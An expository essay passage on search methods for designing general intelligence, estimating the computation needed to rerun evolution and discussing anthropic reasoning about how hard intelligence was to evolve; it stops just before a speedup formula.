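# Undirected, guided and self-improving search for the design of a general intelligence

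## What is searched, and three ways of searching it

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), a paper on how one might produce artificial general intelligence automatically, defines it only roughly, as a machine as smart as a human being or smarter. One way to design such a machine is by search, which means repeatedly proposing a design and testing it. In undirected search, the proposals are blind. In guided search, they draw on knowledge and on the results so far. In self-improving search, the systems found along the way take over part of the searching.

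Clune describes the usual practice in the field as a manual approach, in which researchers invent building blocks one at a time (ways of connecting units, kinds of memory, training methods) and count on somebody later to combine dozens or hundreds of them. He would have an algorithm do both the inventing and the combining. He is confident that this can work in principle because Darwinian evolution, which he calls a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", produced the human mind. But evolution used what he calls unfathomable amounts of computation, so the method of search matters a great deal.

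### A small network and what it costs to test

A neural network that reads handwritten digits might take as input an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Its middle layer has 100 units, each of which multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the 100 results, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest output. The network has 79,400 weights (784 × 100 plus 100 × 10, ignoring a constant at each unit). The weights start as random numbers, so the answers are at first no better than guesses. Training adjusts the weights, a few images at a time, to reduce the errors.

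The *architecture* is the design of the system, as distinct from the weight values it learns. Here it consists of the layers, the number of units in each, the connections between them and, in the broad sense of the word, the rule that adjusts the weights. Trying 200 units instead of 100, or two middle layers instead of one, is a search over architectures. The *search space* is the set of all designs that a given search can propose, so running the search longer will not find a design outside it. A *candidate* is one design taken from the space and tried. The *evaluation* is the test that scores a candidate, here by the share of new images it reads correctly.

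An untrained network's score is a poor guide to how well it will do after training, so the evaluation normally includes the training. Reading one image takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from one image takes about six, because the program must also work out how each weight contributed to the error. Ten passes through 60,000 training images therefore take about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations (FLOP). Scoring the finished network on 10,000 new images takes about 1.6 × 10⁹, or about 1/180 as many.

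The same problem is far worse for a general intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, and assumed as a first approximation that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. Each child machine would need teaching before anyone could judge it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note that evaluating the variants is typically the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and that a test for intelligence plausibly has to include simulated brain development and learning. They add that a well-chosen abstract test might need far fewer operations than an animal's brain performs over a natural lifespan.

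This gives a simple identity:

**total cost = number of candidates tried × cost of evaluating each**

If some evaluations take more work than others, the second factor is the average work per evaluation. The identity leaves out the work of choosing what to try next. This is close to nothing for a random draw, but when a search consults a large model before every proposal, that work belongs in the second factor too. A search can reduce its total work by trying fewer candidates or by doing less work to test each one, but a method that improves one factor may well worsen the other.

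### Undirected, guided and self-improving search

An *undirected search* makes proposals without using earlier results or knowledge about the problem. It can go through the whole space in order or draw designs at random. Turing compared these two methods on the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random, which avoids keeping a record but risks trying the same number twice. He preferred random picking for problems with many solutions, since a systematic search may first have to go through an enormous block that contains none. His puzzle has only one answer, 81. Counting reaches it on the 31st try, while random picking with repeats would take about 150 tries on average.

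Neither method gets far when good designs are very rare. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines jumbling the parts of a car at random. The result would very probably not even be a wheeled cart.

A *guided search*, also called a heuristic search, uses results, rules of thumb or a learned model to choose what to try next. Turing expected his experimenter to work this way. He wrote that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness in one child machine can probably think of the kind of change that would improve it.

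In evolution, mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, but selection makes the variants that reproduce best the starting points for the next round, so earlier results shape later proposals. An *evolutionary algorithm* does the same on a computer by changing candidates at random and keeping the better ones, so it is a weakly guided search. People who speak of "blind evolution" usually mean that the mutations are blind, not that evolution picked whole genomes at random.

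In a *self-improving search*, improved candidates take over the searching, or the search continues with a changed procedure. Yudkowsky separates an object level, the things being improved, from a meta level, the process that improves them, and a self-improving search removes this separation. Natural selection mostly kept it, producing cats and butterflies while the process of mutation and selection stayed nearly the same. He allows a few exceptions, the clearest being sexual recombination, which evolved and then changed how evolution worked. Human science is similar in his account, since discoveries lead to further discoveries while the brain that makes them stays the same.

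The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes finer distinctions in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), separating software that only alters its own code, software that gets better at its task, and software that gets better at improving itself. Only the last is *recursive self-improvement*. On his account, a program might qualify by engineering a faster kind of memory, but not by obtaining more of the kind it already has. He classes genetic algorithms as ordinary self-improvement because their results improve, but they are guided searches in the sense used above as long as the routine that mutates and selects stays fixed.

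The categories also overlap, because "undirected" and "guided" describe how a search picks its next candidate, while "self-improving" describes whether the searcher itself changes. Yampolskiy describes a program that is both undirected and self-improving. It goes through every possible piece of source code up to some length and adopts one that it can prove to be an improvement. He considers this theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible. His alternative is a system competent enough at science to engineer and test its own replacement.

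### Twenty yes/no choices

How many evaluations guidance saves depends on the search space. Suppose that designing a network comes down to 20 yes/no choices, such as whether to include a second middle layer or a connection that skips a layer. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Suppose also that each design always gets the same score when evaluated. This makes the search easier than in practice, where training results vary from run to run.

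If each choice contributes separately to the score, the best design is easy to find. A search can start by evaluating any design, then flip the first choice and evaluate again. It keeps the change if the score went up and otherwise undoes it, then does the same for each remaining choice. That takes 21 evaluations: one for the starting point and one for each choice. An undirected search would have to evaluate all 1,048,576 designs to guarantee finding the best one. The *speedup*, meaning the work needed to reach a result by one method divided by the work needed by another, is about 50,000.

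Now suppose that every design scores zero except the one with every choice correct. A candidate with 19 correct choices then scores the same as one with none, so earlier results can't show which untried designs are closer to the right one. Keeping a record of them only prevents repeats, which reduces the expected number of tries from 1,048,576 to about 524,000, and no other use of the scores can reduce it further.

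Some spaces fall between these extremes, with choices that interact in small groups. If the groups are known, equal in size and contribute separately, the searcher can try every setting of each group in turn while holding the rest fixed. For groups of *g* choices, this takes 1 + (20/*g*)(2*ᵍ* − 1) evaluations.

| Choices in each interacting group | Evaluations | Speedup over trying everything |
|---|---|---|
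| 1 | 21 | about 49,900 |
| 2 | 31 | about 33,800 |
| 4 | 76 | about 13,800 |
| 10 | 2,047 | about 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

The searcher has to know which choices belong together, and that is knowledge about the problem which the scores do not supply for free.

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates the all-or-nothing case. It imagines an organism whose neural network has 20 potential connections, with 20 genes that determine which of them exist. Only one pattern of connections brings any benefit. An evolutionary algorithm without learning never solved the problem, partly because the right pattern was so unlikely to arise by chance. An organism that did have it would also probably not pass it on, because mating with almost any other individual breaks up the combination.

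They then let each gene fix a connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it as a switch for the organism to set during its lifetime. The organism tried random switch settings and kept them if it found the good network. With ten genes right and ten left as switches, each trial has one chance in 1,024 of success; with fifteen right and five left as switches, it has one in 32. Partly correct genes therefore raise an organism's fitness, so selection can improve them gradually. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, a commentary on the paper, likewise says that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. With learning, evolution found the good network after far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms.

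Learning reduced the number of candidates in this search but increased the computation needed to evaluate each one, since every organism now ran many trials. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this is a good trade in biology, because a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism. I would not assume the same for artificial networks without a calculation, because training already accounts for most of the computation.

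 They also limit their own claim: where a space already has smooth slopes, learning adds little.

Nobody has established where the space of designs for intelligence falls between these extremes. Clune reports that building blocks interact, so a version of one module may work well with some modules and badly with others, which rules out the easiest case. Shulman and Bostrom treat it as unknown how far the shape of the space favours hill-climbing, or taking one improving step after another.

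### From the child machine to seed AI

Turing turned to search because he wanted something quicker than writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. At his own pace of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much. He proposed instead to teach a child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection, and hoped that an intelligent experimenter would be faster than evolution had been.

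The statistician I. J. Good added the idea that the machine could help with the design. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested starting with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and working up to that of a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected explosive progress in science to follow and guessed 1978 as the date, but granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. The idea got its name from his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in a volume with a 1965 copyright. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

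The roboticist Hans Moravec appealed to evolution for a different purpose, to show that the goal was within reach. Shulman and Bostrom quote him from 1976 comparing intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had demonstrated before people managed it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, expressed doubt that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec argued that engineers could retrace evolution's small steps without any great theory, and that they were already doing so ten million times as fast. That figure compares the growth of computer memory per decade with the growth of the largest nervous systems per hundred million years. It measures the size of the hardware, and is little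 evidence of how fast anyone was finding good designs to run on it.

Yudkowsky returned to Good's idea and centred his plan on the machine's work on itself. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, credits him with the term "seed AI" for a general intelligence that starts with modest ability and improves by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. In his essay, he stresses that the rewriting must extend to the system's full understanding of its own design.

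These proposals leave three questions open. How many candidates would each kind of search have to test, and how many operations would each candidate take? How much do guidance and self-improvement speed up the search compared with blind trial, and in which search spaces? Does a system that understands its own design improve faster than one that only tries changes and keeps those that work?

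## What a rerun of evolution would cost, and what its success shows

Biological evolution is the only search known to have produced a general intelligence, so the resources it used give a first idea of what a weakly guided search might need. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum (2004) that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Baum used this figure to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. A stretch of DNA only 1,000 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible sequences, so selection must have kept the search within a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

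### Pricing a billion years of nervous systems

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation by counting neurons rather than creatures, because testing for intelligence requires running a brain and most creatures are microbes without one. They count only from the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. Engineers have electric power and do not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, which may have taken up much of the earlier selection. Baum argued that some of the earlier evolution matters too, because the way genomes are organised helps an evolutionary search.

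The count begins with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects, which dominate animal life on land. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons and a honeybee just under 10⁶, while most small insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, an estimate Shulman and Bostrom consider somewhat high. They add a factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, and arrive at 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or under 10¹⁸ altogether.

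The next input is the work of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did. The required speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s), is therefore:

**10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOP/s per neuron**

| Kind of neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year |
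|---|---|---|
| High-level model that lumps neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP/s |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ FLOP/s |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s |

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Their inputs support the upper end but not the lower one. Their least demanding neuron model uses 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which makes the minimum 10³⁴. A minimum of 10³¹ would require a model that uses a thousandth of an operation per second per neuron, and the paper has none. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for high-level models twice.

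The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would have added about 15 orders of magnitude, bringing the K computer's successors to almost exactly 10³¹ FLOP/s. At the same pace, reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ about 190.

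People usually describe a training run by its total number of operations, which makes it awkward to compare with a speed. Over a year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the published range comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, and the corrected lower end is 3 × 10⁴¹. These figures cover only nervous systems, not bodies or surroundings.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a widely read report that forecast when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared the computation such software might need with several biological quantities, or anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, the total computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give its three inputs.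 Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, and the average one performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, roughly as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. (A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but with inputs this rough a factor of three does not matter.)

This is very close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, because in both calculations life performs 10²⁵ operations a second. The agreement is partly luck. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figures imply about 3 × 10²³ neurons at some 33 FLOP/s each, which is far fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom assume and more computation per neuron.

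Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP can also be split into the number of candidates evolution tested and the computation used to test each one. If a worm lives for about 10⁶ seconds, or twelve days, her figures amount to 10³¹ worms at 10¹⁰ FLOP each. Training the previous section's small digit-reading network once takes about 30 times as much computation as one such worm's whole life. The same total would cover far fewer animals with larger brains. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, twenty years of growing up takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would cover about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ childhoods, which is still more than a million times the number of people ever born.

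Cotra meant the anchor as a soft upper bound, assuming that human-made architectures and training methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it only 10% weight in her forecast. Some critics argue that it is too high, and others that it is too low.

Most people who think the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too low point to the environment. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, objects that brains did not evolve on their own. A rerun would also need a world complex enough to reward intelligence, bodies that connect the brains to it, and a space of architectures as rich as the one evolution explored. She thinks the world and the bodies could take a significant share of the total computation but does not say how much. Nuño Sempere suggested some yardsticks. The computer game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and Ahuja and Schmidt calculate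 that running it for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A simulation of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

But these figures cover only one computer, which 10²¹ animals would have to share. Giving each animal its own Minecraft world would raise the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. An intermediate option is to give the environment as much computation as the brains, which is 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That might be more than enough for a world with a few large animals but far too little for one that tracks every worm. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out how coarse the world could be and still produce intelligence, but gave up after about fifteen hours. They also doubted whether the answer would count as an evolution anchor, since it would rest on speculation about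 what evolution could have done in a coarser world.

A blogger known as Meandering Moose went to the other extreme and proposed simulating molecules. Simulating the last billion years this way would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, assuming one operation per second for each atom, 10²⁸ atoms in a human body, 10¹⁰ bodies and a factor of a million for everything else alive. Ahuja and Schmidt reply that the factor of a million is arbitrary, that one operation per second for each atom is almost certainly too few, and that many of those atoms had nothing to do with intelligence.

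Ege Erdil tried to avoid the question of detail by starting from energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which would allow at most about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year at the temperature of space. Erdil lowered this figure because one operation takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use far more energy than the physical minimum, most sunlight does nothing for evolution, and the Earth is about 100 times warmer than space. That leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of living things and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the human brain as the standard, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body. They offer the lower number as their best upper bound, but it bounds only the computation that organisms performed. They note that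 simulating a natural process may take more energy than the process itself did.

Lin's point about architectures bears most directly on how much computation a search would need, but it includes no number. She proposes measuring the space of brain designs open to evolution and estimating how much computation various algorithms would need to search it. This space is hard even to specify. Brains have tangled connections running both forwards and backwards, and their wiring changes during life, while a standard neural network keeps the structure it began with. A search limited to such networks might never reach some designs that evolution could, however much computation it had.

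On the other side, Marius Hobbhahn thinks evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky would drop biological anchors altogether, because he expects AI to advance through new kinds of algorithm whose computing requirements nobody can infer from animals. Both object to searching as evolution did, but their objections don't address how much computation evolution itself used.

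### The distance from today's training runs

Published estimates put the training compute of Grok 4, a language model that the company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. If the largest training run grew fivefold every year, it would pass the anchor in about 20 years, since 5ⁿ = 2 × 10¹⁴ when n is about 20. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, uses a slower growth rate of 3.6 times a year, taken from figures by the research institute Epoch.

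| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years at 5× a year | Years at 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end as published | 3 × 10³⁸ | 17 | 21 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 | 24 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 26 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end corrected | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 | 27 |
| Erdil, from the Earth's energy | 10⁴⁵ | 26 | 33 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 | 45 |

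A starting point ten times larger, if some newer model has already reached it, would take less than two years off any row. (Astral Codex Ten gives the anchor itself as 10⁴⁵, which is Erdil's result and not Cotra's.)

Improvements in training methods seem to shorten the wait further. By Epoch's figures, they make each operation three times as useful every year, and together with the growth in hardware this multiplies "effective" computation by 10.7 a year. At that rate the gap to 10⁴¹ closes in 14 years. This shorter estimate applies only if we read the anchor as Cotra did, as a guess at what training a neural network might need, because better ways of training language models do not reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm.

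Growth at these rates is very unlikely to last for two decades. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of ten times the computing power in 6.7 years is a factor of 1.41 a year. If cheaper hardware supplies that much of the fivefold annual growth, larger budgets and longer runs must supply the remaining factor of about 3.5. A run that cost $100 million at the start would cost a trillion dollars after about seven years, and tens of thousands of times the world's present annual output by the twentieth year. Companies can lengthen their runs instead of spending more per month, but they can't keep doing so for decades.

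Energy is also a limit. The leading AI chips of the mid-2020s perform around 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, or about 25,000 years of the sunlight in Erdil's energy budget. Chips would have to become many thousands of times more efficient before anyone could consider running the calculation on Earth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar gap in a comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He took Bostrom's estimate to be 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s sustained for a year, and guessed that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, which he expected to shrink to between 5 and 15 over 35 years. Over a year, his $500 billion would have paid for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times the estimate for Grok 4. He still thought that even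 a 10% chance of such a project becoming affordable within 20 years would be extremely interesting.

### What an engineer could leave out

These calculations all assume that an engineer would repeat evolution, including its waste. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list ways this slowed it down. A cleverer animal often needs more energy or a longer childhood, so selection may go against it. In a very deadly environment, animals have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always proved lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, where a person would notice the problem and try a larger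 change.

An engineer could select for intelligence directly and arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that the next step is always within reach. A commenter in the 2014 reading group, torekp, pointed out that a computer search can also kill off most of its population, and can let candidates reproduce according to their test scores without making them find food or mates. Replacing a seventy-year life with an hour-long test would shorten each evaluation by a factor of about 600,000, though the saving would be far smaller for a worm that lives twelve days.

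Shulman and Bostrom write that for all they know, all this could save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" of computation, and they find no good basis for choosing among these figures. Applied to Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, these savings would leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. One modern AI chip can do 10¹⁶ FLOP in about ten seconds, and it is hard to believe that so little would be enough. But taking 25 orders of magnitude off the upper end of Shulman and Bostrom's range leaves 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4. With the lower end corrected, their range and possible savings together allow anything from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

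Another participant in the reading group, leplen, doubted that computation was the real obstacle. Somebody would have to devise a series of tests that leads random variation towards general intelligence, and leplen saw no sign that anyone knew how. The objection seems right, and it removes part of the computation that selecting directly for intelligence was expected to save. Such selection is efficient only if the tests measure general intelligence. If they reward some narrow skill, all the computation would go into producing specialists.

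### Two arguments from evolution's success

People have drawn optimistic conclusions from evolution without doing any of this arithmetic. The Alignment Forum entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* summarizes the reasoning: a slow and erratic process produced human intelligence, so intelligent people with a plan should manage it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom find two different arguments in such remarks.

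The premises of the *argument from evolutionary algorithms* are that evolution produced human intelligence without especially great difficulty, and that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of the process. Its conclusion is that running evolutionary algorithms on these computers will produce human-level intelligence. This requires the amounts of computation in the table above to become feasible, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that they will. They estimate that clever search might have to reduce the computation by as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

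The *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution's success as a sign that workable designs are not too rare or too hard to reach, and concludes that engineers will find one by whatever means suit them. It makes no claim about computers repeating evolution, but it needs the premise that whatever was not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman supports this premise with the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people achieved more easily than evolution could. Engineers have theory, planning and foresight, whereas evolution had huge populations and a great deal of time. On this view, the difficulty evolution faced is an upper limit, and human designers should find the problem much easier.

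Three favourable examples do not establish a general rule, and someone could also list things that living cells do and engineers cannot. Shulman and Bostrom say that faith in engineers needs support from outside the argument. They add that anyone with enough of that faith does not need evolution as evidence, since engineers that capable could solve even problems that were extremely hard for blind search.

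Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their paper explaining why the fact that evolution did produce it is not a good enough reason to accept this assumption, though most people would readily accept it for that reason.

### Every observer comes from a planet where it worked

They describe two possible worlds. In the "non-hard" case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the "hard" case, workable designs are rare and no such path exists, so only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces intelligence. Astronomers in either world would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet, because planets where it never evolved have no astronomers. This is an *observation selection effect*,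 in which the existence of observers guarantees part of what they observe.

Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar, which bats use to find their way. If sonar were very hard to evolve, it would probably not exist on Earth, so its presence is some evidence that it is easy to evolve. This reasoning does not work for intelligence, because anyone able to reason about the question would find intelligence on their own planet, however hard it was to evolve.

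This effect also bears on how much computation a rerun would need. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through great luck, a simulation of one Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it, and a reliable search would have to cover a great many planets. How much computation to add for luck depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is an unsettled question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading answers with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

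Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as though you were randomly chosen from the observers who exist in your reference class, such as all human beings. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Your room number therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Before you learn your room number, this favours tails by 100 to 1. The room number then cancels that advantage, leaving even odds.

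The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions lead to completely different conclusions about evolution. A self-sampler whose reference class is evolved intelligent beings learns nothing from being one, because in both the hard and non-hard cases all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Someone who accepts self-indication favours the non-hard case by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it contains that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that even if all the other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times more probable, such a person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

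The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would appear as late as humans did, about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, or see no sign of aliens. The assumption therefore favours evolution that is fairly reliable but slow. Its larger difficulty is that it settles a question about biology with hardly any biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom leave readers to decide whether they can accept this, and turn to the evidence that remains informative under the self-sampling assumption.

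### What the timing of evolution shows

The Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so intelligence evolved roughly four-fifths of the way through the available time. If it had appeared in the first hundredth, that would have been strong evidence that it evolves easily. The physicist Brandon Carter concluded from the late date that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, probably, and that most planets like the Earth become uninhabitable before it evolves. He reasoned that the two times are unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if they were nearly equal, and that if the usual time were much shorter, people would probably have appeared much earlier.

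The same dates limit how many improbable steps evolution can have needed. Suppose intelligence requires several *hard steps* in a fixed order, each with a small constant chance of happening in any year and an average waiting time longer than the planet's habitable period. The first cell and the first nervous system are possible examples. Among the rare planets that complete *n* such steps in time, the share that finish within the first fraction *x* of the period is *xⁿ*. For the Earth, *x* is about 0.8. With seven steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish as early as ours did. With 20 steps, only about 1% would, and with 100 steps, about two in ten billion. Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps.

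It is difficult to tell which steps these were. The economist Robin Hanson compares the problem to picking five locks in an hour by trial and error, when only successful attempts are reported. One lock might take an hour on average and another a hundred hours, but in the successful attempts both opened in about a quarter of an hour, because all five had to open within the hour. Likewise, the dates of the great evolutionary inventions don't show how lucky each one was. But several hard steps are unlikely to fall close together, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

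The formula also gives an idea of how much computation luck would add to a rerun. Ahuja and Schmidt report a calculation by Erdil that uses Hanson's model of expanding civilisations, in which one such civilisation arises for every 10²⁰ planets after about six hard steps. Simulating 10²⁰ planets would raise the computation required from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁶¹. But as long as success is improbable, the chance of completing *n* steps grows as the *n*th power of the time, so it is far more efficient to run one planet for longer than to run many side by side. With six steps, a run about 2,000 times longer makes success roughly 10²⁰ times more likely. With three steps, the low end of Hanson's range, the run has to be about five million times longer to achieve the same increase. This fits Erdil's conclusion that the correction for luck is at most about six orders of magnitude. He also argues that the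 correction may be zero if the abilities that matter appeared in the last ten million years, since hard steps in the model are about 300 million years apart.

The model can miss one kind of obstacle to the evolution of intelligence. Suppose that nervous systems arise easily, that nearly all of them are of a kind that can never evolve into a human-level brain, and that whichever kind comes first crowds out the rest. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, but on the few that started with the right kind, the timing of evolution would look ordinary. Engineers could run into similar dead ends, though Shulman and Bostrom expect people to be better at backing out of them.

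### What crows and octopuses show

For a self-sampler, the most informative abilities are those that evolved more than once. Observers are bound to find every ability they need in their own line of ancestors, but not necessarily in other lines. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have large central nervous systems, remember what they learn and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in some respects.

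This is good evidence that evolution can produce learning, memory and tool use without unusual luck, starting from a worm. Shulman and Bostrom think it rules out many of the ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

It tells us much less about what came before the worm. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same source, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once, so the evolution of neurons may itself have been extraordinarily unlikely. The common ancestor may also have carried some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lines of animals, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins that those animals' common ancestor already had. The laws of physics and the geology of the Earth might also have been unusually favourable, though it is hard to see why that would matter to someone designing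 a computer program.

The evidence also stops short of human-level intelligence. An octopus might owe its abilities to a kind of brain that cannot develop much further, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards general intelligence. The fact that human-level intelligence has appeared only once does not show that it is hard to evolve from animal intelligence, because the first species to reach it wiped out or displaced its nearest rivals, and would have done so even if that final stage were easy.

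Shulman's slides narrow the remaining possibilities to three. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there is a worm with a nervous system. There may be one hard step between animals like crows and human beings. Or the worm's brain may have been, by great luck, of a kind that could be extended. That luck would matter less to engineers than it did to evolution, because engineers can dissect animal nervous systems and start from a design that already works. A hard step just below the human level would leave them with no finished example except the human brain, and a simulated evolution might repeatedly produce crows and octopuses without getting any further.

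## How guidance reduces the cost of a search

Shulman and Bostrom guess that an engineer could use 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution. Their guess doesn't specify the source of the savings, which must come from testing fewer candidates or using less computation per test.

### The speedup formula

Suppose every proposal has the same chance *p* of being good enough. The search then needs 1/*p* proposals on average. If each one takes an amount of work *e* to evaluate and *c* to choose, the average total is (*e* + *c*)/*p*. For a random draw, *c* is close to zero. Dividing the cost of the undirected search by the cost of the guided one gives:

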